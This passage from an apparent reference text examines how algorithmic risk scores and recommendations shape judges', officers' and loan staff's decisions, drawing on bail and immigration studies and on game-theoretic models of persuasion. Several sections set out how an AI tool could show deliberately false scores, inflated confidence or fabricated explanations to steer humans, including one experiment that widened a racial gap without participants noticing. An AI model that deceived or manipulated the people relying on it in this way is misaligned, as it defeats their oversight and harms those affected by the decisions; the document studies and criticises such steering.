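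The harm is much smaller when the tool has a lot of information that the judge lacks. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the algorithm each have half of the information, and the two halves are independent and equally useful. With the same costs as above, the judge alone would lose an average of 0.40 units per defendant. A recommendation cuts this to 0.20. Even if the judge were so afraid of blame that they never released anyone against the recommendation, the loss would rise only to about 0.23.

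#### What the designer can do

McLaughlin and Spiess's main remedy is to give the distorting recommendation less often. If judges are too afraid to ignore "detain", the tool should reserve it for riskier defendants. In the example where the algorithm and the judge each have half of the information, the best threshold for recommending "detain" is an estimated risk of 50% if judges don't fear blame. This is far above the 20% threshold that would be best if the algorithm decided alone, because the judge can still catch many of the risky people it lets through. But even extreme fear of blame would raise the best threshold only to about 56%, so moving the threshold can't solve much of the problem.

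Adding a "don't know" output may help more. The judge learns that the risk is in the middle and can decide without going against any advice. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if "don't know" carries no extra penalty, some version of this design always does at least as well as either the judge or the algorithm alone.

Showing a score instead of a recommendation may not remove the pressure. A doctor may read a high risk score as advice to order a test, and a judge might expect trouble for releasing someone who scored 6 out of 6, even without "detain" written next to the score. In the model, if the judge feels this pressure, hiding scores near the threshold can improve decisions, but if the judge doesn't, hiding them would only do harm.

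All of this assumes that the judge's threshold was right to begin with. If it was, and the judge already sees the score, McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that the designer should not add an explicit recommendation. Kentucky's legislature plainly thought that judges were too strict and wanted them to be more lenient. In that case, a recommendation that reduces blame for leniency can correct a distortion, because fear of visible mistakes was pushing judges towards money bail. Whether the recommendation improves decisions depends on whether the judges' or the legislature's threshold is better, which is a value judgement.

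### Removing a recommendation in immigration detention

Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a risk-assessment tool when they decide whether to detain someone during immigration proceedings. The tool could originally recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, ICE stopped it from recommending release, which was the opposite of the change Kentucky made.

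*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions before and after that date. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers could still release people against the tool's advice, and they did so slightly more often than before, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

The size of the drop is surprising because Hausman found that officers had overridden the release recommendation well over half the time while it existed. They almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. We would expect this difference if officers worry more about a release that goes wrong than about a needless detention. In that case, losing the release recommendation could matter even though officers often overrode it, because it had given those who wanted to release someone some official support.

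Unlike Albright's study, this one can't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. ICE changed how the tool calculated flight risk at the same time, so officers saw different scores as well as different advice. It also cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Any of these changes could have reduced releases.

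ICE officers also answer to supervisors, while judges are independent. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how a judge would respond than of how an agency can change its policy through software. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other policy change. Kentucky's legislature made its change openly by passing a law, but someone outside ICE could easily have missed an edit to the agency's risk tool.

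### Judges before an election

If judges follow recommendations partly to avoid blame, they should follow them more when the public is watching. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before competitive partisan elections, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly after the vote.

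A judge learns nothing new from an election about whether a particular defendant will come to court, so changed beliefs about risk are an unlikely explanation. Another possible explanation is that the mix of defendants changed, so Angelova and colleagues tracked defendants' scores and charges in each quarter around the election.

The result supports the idea that blame matters, but it doesn't prove that the recommendation changed judges' decisions. Judges who want to look tough before an election might detain more high-risk defendants even without a tool, and that would also count as following its advice more often. Pretrial misconduct rates changed little, so there is no sign that the extra agreement with the algorithm made the public much safer.

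## How far a score can steer a human with fixed habits

In Kentucky, judges changed their decisions after the legislature added a recommendation to the scores, which stayed the same. A designer could also change decisions by altering the score itself. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, asked how much control this would give the designer over a judge or loan manager who responds to scores in a fixed way. Developers normally train a tool to predict accurately. If they instead trained it to produce the best final decisions, it might show inaccurate scores to people who misread accurate ones, even if nobody intended to deceive them.

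For each case, let $m$ be the decision the designer wants, $n$ the score on display and $y$ the human's final decision. All three run from 0 to 1, and higher numbers are better for the defendant or applicant. The decision could be an interest rate, for example, converted to this scale. The human follows a rule

$$y = g(n, x'),$$

where $x'$ stands for the facts about the person that the human pays attention to. The algorithm has those facts and usually many others. (Xu and Dean call $n$ a recommendation, but it is a score in the sense used here because it doesn't name an action.)

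The algorithm has full control over a case if and only if some score $n$ between 0 and 1 makes $g(n, x')$ equal to $m$, meaning that the human would make decision $m$ for this kind of person when shown that score.

Suppose a judge's decision never goes above 0.6 for people facing a certain charge, whatever the score. The algorithm can lead the judge to a decision of 0.5 but not 0.8. A narrow range doesn't reduce the designer's control if the designer's targets fall inside it. For example, if a judge considers only harsh sentences for murder, and the designer wants a harsh sentence in every murder case, the algorithm still gives the designer full control.

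### A loan manager who treats 80% as 67%

People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Xu and Dean's loan example uses a manager with this habit, whose rule is

$$g(n) = \frac{n^{0.5}}{n^{0.5} + (1-n)^{0.5}}.$$

The manager acts as if the odds of repayment were the square root of the odds the score implies. If the algorithm reports its true estimate of 0.80, the odds are 4 to 1, but the manager acts as if they were 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. To make the manager act on odds of 4 to 1, the algorithm has to report odds of 16 to 1, a score of 0.94.

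The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Algorithm's estimate | Manager's response to an honest score | Altered score that gets the right response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The manager is too cautious about good applicants and too generous to bad ones, so the altered scores have to make good applicants look safer than they are and bad ones look riskier.

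A more general version of the rule has two numbers that can differ from person to person:

$$\frac{y}{1-y} = \delta\left(\frac{n}{1-n}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how strongly the human responds to differences in the score, and $\delta$ measures how favourably they treat this kind of person at any given score. The loan manager has $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$. As long as $\gamma$ is above zero, each possible decision results from exactly one displayed score, so the algorithm can produce any of these decisions by choosing which score to display.

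### Two defendants who should be treated alike

In Xu and Dean's bail example, the score is the chance that a defendant will appear in court, so a higher score favours a more lenient decision. The judge notices only the defendant's gender and is more lenient towards women. A man and a woman should both get a decision of 0.4, but if the judge saw their true scores, the decision would be too lenient for the woman and too harsh for the man. The algorithm therefore shows 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man, and the judge decides on 0.4 for both.

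The judge in this example isn't necessarily prejudiced. Women may be more likely to appear in court, and a judge who knows this might adjust for it without realising that the score already does, which would again count the same fact twice.

The altered scores produce equal treatment only from this judge. Another judge who took the scores at face value would think the man far more likely to appear in court than the woman, although their risks are the same. The magistrates in Harris County differ from one another this much.

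### Learning the habit from honest scores

The algorithm can't choose the right altered score unless someone has worked out the human's rule. Xu and Dean show that records from a period of unaltered scores can be enough to work it out, if the rule's general form is known and two conditions hold.

One requirement is that the score sometimes differs between people who look the same to the human. Suppose two applicants look the same to the loan manager but have honest scores of 0.80 and 0.90, and the manager responds with 0.67 and 0.75. In odds, the scores are 4 and 9 and the responses are 2 and 3. Only $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$ fit both, so two decisions are enough to determine the manager's whole rule for this kind of applicant.

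Honest scores often differ between applicants who look alike to the human, because the algorithm uses facts that the human ignores. If both used exactly the same facts, these applicants would always have the same score, and the designer might have to add random noise to the displayed scores to see how the human reacts.

The other condition is that the facts the human uses must vary separately. If income always rose in exact proportion to age, no amount of data could show which of the two the manager was rewarding.

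An honest track record is therefore no protection against later steering, since it supplies the data that steering requires.

### What the model assumes

Xu and Dean present their results as a limit on what is possible in ideal conditions. They assume that the algorithm can identify the right decision in every case, and that the human has no private information, applies the rule without random variation and never changes it.

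#### No private information

The Harris County study suggests that this assumption often fails. Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of the decisions that simple models could not explain. They traced all 100 to errors on forms, records from outside the county, or details that the magistrate knew but the dataset lacked. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. In two family assault cases with the same class of charge, the magistrate released only one defendant because the other's assault was more severe.

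Adjusting scores to offset a human's habits can be a mistake when the human has information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose a loan officer keeps refusing cannery workers with good scores because the officer knows that the local cannery is about to close. An algorithm that treats every difference between $m$ and $y$ as bias would attribute these refusals to harshness towards cannery workers and raise their scores.

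Xu and Dean suggest that an algorithm could ask the human for such information or try to separate it from bias, which they expect to be difficult. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) later modelled a yes-or-no decision by a human who has private information but updates their beliefs rationally instead of following a fixed habit.

#### No noise or error

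Small errors about the human's habits do less damage. Suppose the algorithm shows the loan manager a score of 0.94, calculated for a $\gamma$ of 0.5. If $\gamma$ is really 0.6, the manager responds with 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the unaltered score. If $\gamma$ is 0.4, the responses are 0.75 and 0.64. In both cases the altered score brings the response closer to the target of 0.80. But if the manager takes scores at face value, the response is 0.94, whereas the unaltered score would have produced the target.

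#### A rule that never changes

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proposes that a judge's response to a tool is likely to depend on trust, capacity limits and exposure to the tool. Kentucky's judges also drifted back towards their old habits within a few years. A designer would therefore have to keep relearning how judges respond to the tool.

Altering the scores may itself change how people respond to them. A manager who tracked results would find that only 80% of the borrowers shown as having a 94% chance of repaying had repaid, and would have good reason to stop believing the scores. Later theory, such as *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025), therefore limits the designer to predictions that remain credible to the people who use them.

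### Experiments with altered displays

People in experiments are less predictable than Xu and Dean's loan manager, but a learned model of their habits can still steer them.

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two periods a painting came from. After answering, participants saw the AI's advice and its confidence, and could revise their answer. The researchers used thousands of these responses to model how people react to advice, then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make the final answers most accurate.

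The best change was to show more confidence than the AI had, without changing which answer it favoured. The displayed odds are a constant multiplied by a power of the honest odds, which resembles Xu and Dean's formula. The researchers then randomly gave new participants either the honest or the altered confidence. In a UK test with 50 people for each of two tasks, the altered confidence raised final accuracy by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The gain was also statistically significant when the researchers combined the UK and US results.

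The gains were larger on tasks where the advice was about 90% accurate than where it was 78% accurate. This makes sense because extra confidence makes people follow the advice more. It would probably do harm if the advice were worse than their own judgement. None of the participants were experts doing their jobs. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

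Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, altered the explanation shown beside an AI's yes-or-no prediction but not the prediction itself. In one task, members of an online panel judged whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The explanation showed how much each fact, such as age or past crimes, had counted for or against the defendant. Li and Yin trained a model on 80 people's decisions, and it predicted such decisions correctly about 79% of the time. They then used it to generate false explanations designed to push people towards a chosen answer while still supporting the AI's prediction.

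One set of explanations was meant to make people expect Black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. Compared with standard explanations, it widened the racial gap in how often people wrongly predicted reoffending. Another set made decisions more accurate, as intended. Participants rated both sets about as transparent and useful as the standard ones.

The same technique therefore worked for both a harmful goal and a helpful one, and the people it influenced showed no sign of noticing in either case. This also means that a tool could still steer people this way if it gave a recommendation instead of a score, as long as it gave reasons for its advice.

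### When the decision is yes or no

Xu and Dean leave open the case where the human can only say yes or no. The derivation below is this reference's own extension of their model.

Suppose a loan officer has the same habit as the manager above and approves an application when $g(n, x')$ is at least 0.75, which means odds of 3 to 1. The officer acts on the square root of the displayed odds, so those odds must be at least 9 to 1 for approval. The officer therefore approves applications with a score of 0.90 or higher and refuses the rest.

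In general, if the officer approves when $g$ is at least $t$, the switching score $s$ is given by

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{1}{\delta}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The algorithm can now get an applicant with an 80% chance of repayment approved by showing any score from 0.90 to 1, instead of exactly 0.94. It can show 0.95 to leave a margin in case the estimate of the switching score is slightly wrong.

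Controlling a yes-or-no decision also requires altering fewer scores. Suppose 1,000 applicants have chances of repayment spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the lender wants to approve everyone at 75% or above. If the scores are accurate, the officer approves only the 200 applicants at 90% or above. The algorithm can get the 300 applicants between 75% and 90% approved by raising their scores, and leave the other 700 scores unchanged. It would have to alter almost all 1,000 to control a continuous decision.

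The six levels of the PSA can lead to at most six different decisions for one kind of defendant, which is too few to match every possible $m$. But six levels can be enough to control a yes-or-no decision, because the algorithm needs only one level that leads to "yes" and one that leads to "no".

#### What past decisions reveal

Suppose that, among applicants of one kind, the officer refused everyone with an honest score of 0.89 or lower and approved everyone with a score of 0.91 or higher. The switching score must lie between 0.89 and 0.91. The records don't show why the officer switches there, and at least three explanations fit.

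| Officer | $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | Approves when $g$ is at least | Treats a score of 0.80 as | Switches at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads probabilities | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Has a stricter standard | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Is harsh towards this kind of applicant | 1 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

These officers would respond differently to a score of 0.80 if they gave continuous responses, but when they say only yes or no, all three make the same decisions about these applicants. The algorithm can steer all three equally well because it needs only the score at which their decisions switch.

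A similar problem arises in real bail data. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studied whether judges in New York City misjudge defendants' risk. Release decisions alone can't answer this, because a judge who seems mistaken may instead have different preferences or private information. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also warns that a judge's prediction is hard to infer from the decision.

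Rambachan assumed that some facts, such as past missed court dates, affect a judge's beliefs about risk but not the judge's preferences. Rambachan also used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to help set limits on how detained defendants might have behaved if released. Under these assumptions, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about who would miss court. They reacted too little to the differences between low-risk and high-risk defendants. This resembles a $\gamma$ below 1, although the judges were responding to facts about the case and not to a displayed score.

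#### Where control fails

An officer who never lends to people with a recent bankruptcy has no switching score for them, so the algorithm can't get such an applicant approved by changing the score. In the formula above, a score of 1 always produces a response of 1, so the formula is probably wrong for people with firm rules.

Past decisions may not reveal such a rule. If the officer has refused every bankrupt applicant, but none had an honest score above 0.85, the officer might start approving them at 0.90 or might refuse them at any score.

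#### A score or a recommendation?

Suppose the lender replaces the score with an honest "approve" for everyone at 75% or above. In the group of 1,000, these applicants have an average chance of 87.5%. If the officer who misreads probabilities treats "approve" as a score of 0.875, the response is about 0.73, just below 0.75, so the officer refuses all 500. Honest scores would have led to 200 approvals and altered scores to 500. When a human treats a recommendation purely as information, an algorithm that can choose the score has more influence than one that can only recommend approval.

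But the Kentucky results suggest that a recommendation can also change how much blame the human risks for a decision. If "approve" protected the officer from blame enough to lower their standard from 0.75 to 0.70, the same response of 0.73 would lead to 500 approvals, and the lender would get everything it wanted without altering any scores.

### Correcting a bias or moving the blame

Suppose the officer sees an altered score of 0.94, approves the loan and the borrower defaults. The alteration can be defended on the grounds that the applicant really had an 80% chance of repaying and the officer meant to approve anyone above 75%. With the unaltered score, the officer would have refused the loan, against their own standard. Vodrahalli and colleagues similarly describe their altered confidence as a possible "nudge" to help people absorb what a probability means.

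Xu and Dean also describe a possibility they call "accountability laundering", in which the human appears to make the decision and has to answer for it, while the people who designed the algorithm get the result they wanted without being held accountable. In this case, the officer would have to explain a default on a loan they approved because of a false number.

The first defence is harder to rely on when the decision is yes-or-no. By altering the score, the lender restores the officer's own standard if the officer misreads probabilities, but overrules that standard if the officer is simply stricter. The lender can't tell from past decisions which it is doing, so it can gain control without knowing whether there was a bias to correct.

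Overruling a standard is a value judgement, as is choosing any threshold. The lender could openly tell its officers to approve everyone at 75% or above. Raising those applicants' scores to at least 0.90 would lead to the same loans but give officers no instruction to question. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a related problem in government as "value laundering", where an AI system gives cover to political choices that should go through a democratic process. This concern is stronger for a court than for a private lender, because the public has a claim to know how much risk its courts accept.

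A steered human can also look independent. The judge in the bail example decides on 0.4 after seeing a score of 0.27, and again after seeing 0.64. Anyone who compared the decisions with the scores would conclude that the judge was deciding independently, although both decisions are what the designer wanted.

Adjusting scores to steer the human also makes decisions harder for defendants and applicants to understand and question. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that oversight should also protect their ability to do both. If the woman in the bail example asked for her score, she would learn that it was 0.27. She could check every fact behind it without discovering that the algorithm had lowered it to offset the judge's leniency.

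Accurate information can sometimes correct the same bias. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) asked people to estimate how well others had done on a maths test, given their age, gender and education. Participants also saw the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants on average estimated lower scores for women than for men, although the women had done better. When it covered only test-takers of the same gender, the gap in the estimates was indistinguishable from zero. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a designer should try a more informative score before a false one. Accurate averages would not help with someone who knowingly favours one group.

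Telling people about their mistakes may not be enough. A lender could also show its officers a coarser but true message, like the "above 50" that helped Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists, or openly take some decisions away from them. In Rambachan's simulations for New York, replacing judges only where they made systematic mistakes did at least as well as leaving every decision to them. Replacing them entirely did up to 25% worse under some ways of weighing missed court dates against detention.

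Altering scores is hard to justify outside an experiment. A lender that knows an officer is misreading the scores can instead explain the problem, change the display honestly or take over the decision. Without that knowledge, the lender has no good basis for claiming that a false score is a correction.

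## What changes when the human and the algorithm want different things

A false score can steer someone with fixed habits, but a judge who expects false scores will correct for them. Xu and Dean's second model includes such a judge, who reads probabilities correctly but wants more lenient decisions than the algorithm's designer does, at least for some kinds of defendant.

### Each side corrects for the other

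Suppose the designer wants the decision to equal the defendant's true chance of appearing in court, while the judge wants it to reflect twice the true odds. They take turns adopting the rule that works best against the other's current rule, without thinking ahead. The table follows a defendant whose true chance is 50%.

| Round | Who changes their rule | Score shown | Judge multiplies its odds by | Decision |
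|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge | 0.50 (honest) | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Designer | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Judge | 0.33 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Designer | 0.20 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Judge | 0.20 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Designer | 0.11 | 8 | 0.50 |

In round 2, the designer has full control. In round 3, the judge works out that a score of 0.33 now stands for a risk of 0.50 and doubles the odds again. The scores keep falling as the rounds continue, and whoever moved last gets the decision they want.

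By round 20, the algorithm would show 0.001 for this defendant and 0.009 for someone with a 90% chance of appearing. A judge who saw enough decimal places could still tell them apart, but a display in whole percentages would show 0% and 1%. If the game went on forever, nearly everyone would score 0 and the judge would learn almost nothing from the scores.

Xu and Dean don't explain how the judge finds out that the scores are false, though court records could reveal it.

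### Why only intervals are credible

Xu and Dean also let both sides choose their rules at the same time. For this case, they build on the model of advice in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), where an informed sender can send any message, true or false, without penalty, and a receiver with different aims then makes a decision. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

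An equilibrium is a pair of rules that neither side wants to change. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it, but the theorem itself was correct.)

The economist Mark Dean (2017) works through a simple case in his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. The truth $m$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The sender wants the decision to equal $m$, the receiver wants it to equal $m + a$, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal.

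Let the sender be a bail algorithm and the receiver a judge, with $a = 0.1$. Exact scores can't be credible, because if the judge believed them, the designer would gain by lowering each one by 0.1. But two messages, "low" and "high", can be credible if the split between them is in the right place. At the split $m_1$, the designer must be indifferent between the two resulting decisions:

$$m_1 - \left(\frac{m_1}{2} + a\right) = \left(\frac{1 + m_1}{2} + a\right) - m_1, \quad \text{so} \quad m_1 = \frac{1}{2} + 2a.$$

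With $a = 0.1$, the split is at 0.7. A judge who hears "low" knows that the average is 0.35, adds 0.1 and decides on 0.45. If the judge hears "high", the average is 0.85 and the decision is 0.95.

These messages are credible because a false one would leave the decision further from what the designer wants than the true one. For a defendant at 0.65, the true message "low" leads to a decision 0.20 below what the designer wants, while "high" would lead to one 0.30 above it. A split at 0.5 would fail because the decisions would be 0.35 and 0.85, and for a defendant at 0.55 the designer would prefer the false message "low".

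The number of possible messages falls as the disagreement grows. Having $N$ of them requires

$$a < \frac{1}{2N(N-1)}.$$

A gap of 0.01 allows up to seven messages, but a gap of 0.1 allows at most two. At 0.25 or more, the judge learns nothing in any equilibrium. That outcome remains possible even when the gap is small, because making the messages informative achieves nothing if the judge ignores them.

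The judge and the designer both do worse when the judge can't trust the scores. If the judge could rely on honest scores, every decision would be 0.1 higher than the designer wants, giving the designer a squared loss of 0.01. With two messages, the designer's average squared loss is about 0.04. The designer would therefore gain from a binding promise to show honest scores.

Disagreement can be larger in some cases than in others. In Xu and Dean's bail model, the judge and the designer nearly agree about defendants who are almost certain to appear in court or almost certain not to, so the interval result applies to the cases in between.

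Laboratory experiments partly support the theory. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages became less informative as the players' preferences diverged. But in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders revealed more, and receivers relied on their messages more, than the theory predicts. These senders were people choosing their own messages, so the extra honesty may not carry over to software optimised to control decisions.

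### Fixing the rule in advance

A designer can avoid the cheap-talk problem by committing to a rule before any case arrives. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much such a designer can influence someone who knows the rule and reasons correctly.

The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor chooses one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. An incriminated defendant is therefore exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

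The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions. But nobody has lied, and convicting is still the judge's best choice on the available evidence.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that a designer can replace any such scheme with recommendations that the human always follows, without changing the decisions. The recommendations must meet the obedience condition: following each one is the human's best choice, given what it reveals. A well-chosen recommendation can therefore achieve anything that an altered score can with this kind of human. That was not true of the officer with fixed habits, whom false scores could steer further than an honest "approve".

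Commitment is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow give realistic examples, such as a school that adopts a coarse grading policy. A county that publishes its bail matrix is in a similar position. The assumption is less plausible for a lender whose model is confidential and easy to change.

### A lender at 0.4 and a loan officer at 0.6

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model can also apply to the choice between showing a score and making a recommendation. In a hypothetical case, applicants' chances of repayment are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the lender's algorithm estimates each one correctly. The lender wants to approve everyone above 0.4, but the loan officer wants to approve only those above 0.6, perhaps because defaults count against the officer in performance reviews. The officer has no private information and knows how the algorithm works.

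If the officer sees the scores, they apply their own threshold and approve the top 40% of applicants.

Now suppose the officer sees only "approve" for everyone above 0.4 and "refuse" for everyone else. The applicants marked "approve" have an average chance of 0.7, above the officer's cutoff of 0.6, so the officer approves them all. Those marked "refuse" average 0.2, so the officer refuses them. Both recommendations meet the obedience condition. The 20% of applicants between 0.4 and 0.6 now get loans, as the lender wanted, although the officer would have refused them all after seeing their scores.

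This works because the officer can't tell the applicants above 0.6, who average 0.8, from a smaller group that averages 0.5. The first group's average is high enough to make up for the second's.

To measure the loss, suppose an applicant repays with probability p. Approving the loan is worth p − 0.6 to the officer and p − 0.4 to the lender, and refusing it is worth 0 to both.

| What the officer sees | Applicants approved | Officer's value per applicant | Lender's value per applicant |
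|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 40% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| "Approve" above 0.4 | 60% | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| "Approve" above 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |

When the algorithm gives recommendations instead of scores, the officer loses a quarter of the value of its help. The officer still follows the recommendations because they are much better than no help.

A yes-or-no output can therefore influence the decision more than a score would, even though it contains less information and no false statements. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists benefited from the same kind of pooling, but they had the same aims as the designer. Here, pooling benefits the lender and leaves the officer worse off.

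The result depends on who applies. If applicants' chances ran only from 0.3 to 0.7, those marked "approve" would average 0.55, and the officer would refuse them all. The lender would have more influence if it showed scores instead, because the officer would then approve the applicants above 0.6. For the officer to follow an "approve" recommendation, the lender would have to raise its threshold to 0.5.

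#### How far the lender could go

With chances spread from 0 to 1, a threshold of $t$ gives recommended applicants an average chance of $(1+t)/2$. The officer follows "approve" as long as

$$\frac{1+t}{2} \ge 0.6, \quad \text{which means} \quad t \ge 0.2.$$

At 0.2, the average is exactly 0.6. The officer then does no better by following the advice than by refusing everyone, but following it is still one of the best choices available. Kamenica and Gentzkow found the same pattern in a model of advertising, where a firm designs a product trial that leaves its customers only just willing to buy.

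This lender has no reason to go below 0.4, but one that earned a fee on every loan would choose 0.2. If the officer's own standard were 0.5, closer to what the fee-earning lender wants, that lender could recommend every applicant and reveal nothing. Closer aims can therefore make communication less informative when the designer can commit, whereas they make it more informative in Crawford and Sobel's model.

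The limit of 0.2 leaves no room for error. An officer who learned even a little about an applicant from a phone call might refuse. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) studied people whose choices are partly random and found, for a common type of persuasion problem, that the less rational the person is, the more information the designer's best scheme reveals. A real lender would therefore probably stay some way above 0.2.

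### Disclosing the threshold or showing the score

The officer in this example already knows that the threshold is 0.4, so telling them would change nothing. They know that a third of the recommended applicants fall below 0.6 but not which ones, so they can only approve or refuse the whole group.

Disclosure does limit how far the lender can lower the threshold. Suppose the officer believes the threshold is 0.4, but the lender has secretly lowered it to 0.1. Recommended applicants now average 0.55, and the officer loses 0.045 per applicant by following the advice. An officer who knew the real threshold would stop following it. Disclosure can therefore protect the officer from advice that is worse than no advice, but it can't give them back the decision about applicants between 0.4 and 0.6.

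Showing the officer the score would bring the officer's value back to 0.08, and so would adding a second cutoff at 0.6. With three bands, the officer would refuse the middle one, whose average is 0.5, and approve the top one.

The position of the second cut matters.

| Second cut at | Average between 0.4 and the cut | Officer approves | Officer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | Above 0.5 | 0.075 |
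| 0.6 | 0.50 | Above 0.6 | 0.080 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | Above 0.7 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | Above 0.4 | 0.060 |

A lender could add a "strong approve" label above 0.9 and appear more open, but the officer would make the same decisions as before. An extra band restores the human's control only if it separates cases the human would decide differently.

### Is a ban on false statements enough?

The lender in the example doesn't need to commit to its rule. It recommends exactly the applicants it wants to approve, so it has no reason to mislead the officer about whether an applicant's score is above or below 0.4. This is another advantage of a yes-or-no output for the lender. If it reported exact scores without committing to report them truthfully, the reports would not be credible, because the lender would want to exaggerate the scores of everyone between 0.4 and 0.6.

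A broker who earns a fee on every loan is in a weaker position, because without a commitment the broker would recommend every applicant and the officer would ignore the advice.

A ban on false statements could help this broker steer the officer. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, modelled a seller who may be vague but can't lie. Economists had long expected such a seller to reveal everything. Sellers with the best products would prove their quality, those with slightly worse products would then have to do the same so that buyers didn't assume theirs were even worse, and so on.

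That argument requires the buyer to reward every small improvement, which a buyer who can only say yes or no doesn't do. In one of Shishkin and colleagues' examples, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the buyer buys only if the expected quality is at least 3/4. Any seller in the upper half can truthfully report that quality is "between 1/2 and 1". The average over that range is 3/4, so the buyer is just willing to buy. Sellers at the top gain nothing by proving how good their product is, because the buyer already says yes.

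The broker could do the same by reporting "above 0.2" whenever that was true, and the officer would approve 80% of applicants. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this model, so a ban on lying doesn't determine which outcome occurs. If the officer were setting an interest rate instead, the broker would want to prove the strongest applicants' exact scores to get them better terms, which would make hiding information harder.

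### When the officer knows something useful

The lender has less influence over the officer's decisions when the officer has private information. Suppose the officer learns that a local employer is about to close, which lowers the chance of repayment by 15 percentage points for everyone who works there. Workers marked "approve" now have an average repayment chance of 0.55 instead of 0.70, so the officer refuses them all. That includes a worker with a score of 0.95, whose real chance is 0.80 and whom both the lender and the officer would like to approve. If the officer could see the scores, they would approve every worker who scored above 0.75.

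The lender could get the officer to comply again by raising the threshold for these workers to 0.5, but it would have to know about the closure. If officers often know about such events when the lender doesn't, the lender may get more of what it wants by showing them the score.

Xu studied when a designer should let such a human decide. The range between the two thresholds, here 0.4 to 0.6, is the "disagreement interval". The lender benefits from leaving the decision to the officer only if the officer's information could move their estimate to either side of this interval. If an applicant has a score of 0.5 and the officer's information will move it to either 0.3 or 0.7, the lender would agree with the officer's decision in both cases, so it gains from letting the officer decide. If the information will move the score only to 0.45 or 0.55, the officer will refuse either way, while the lender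 would have approved.

A better-informed officer can be worse for the lender. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.7 and the officer's information moves it to 0.65 or 0.75. The officer approves in both cases, as the lender would. If better information moves the score to 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chances, the officer refuses half of these applicants, although the lender would approve anyone above 0.4. The lender benefits only when the information is strong enough to move some applicants below 0.4.

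Xu also found that an algorithm that gives strong evidence for one outcome and weaker evidence for the other is sometimes better for its designer than the most informative algorithm. Requiring the most accurate output possible, or requiring a human to make every decision, can therefore make some decisions worse by the designer's standard, though those decisions may be better by the officer's.

### When the officer doubts the lender's aims

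So far, the officer has known what the lender wants. Now suppose the officer thinks it equally likely that the algorithm uses a threshold of 0.4 or that it recommends everyone. An "approve" makes the second possibility more likely, because an algorithm that recommends everyone approves more often. The officer's estimate for a recommended applicant is then 0.575, which is below 0.6, so the officer refuses everyone.

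If the threshold is really 0.4, the officer loses 0.06 per applicant and the lender loses 0.18. The lender would make its advice credible and get all the loans it wanted by proving that its threshold is 0.4. Disclosing a threshold can therefore increase the algorithm's influence, even though people usually recommend disclosure as a check on it.

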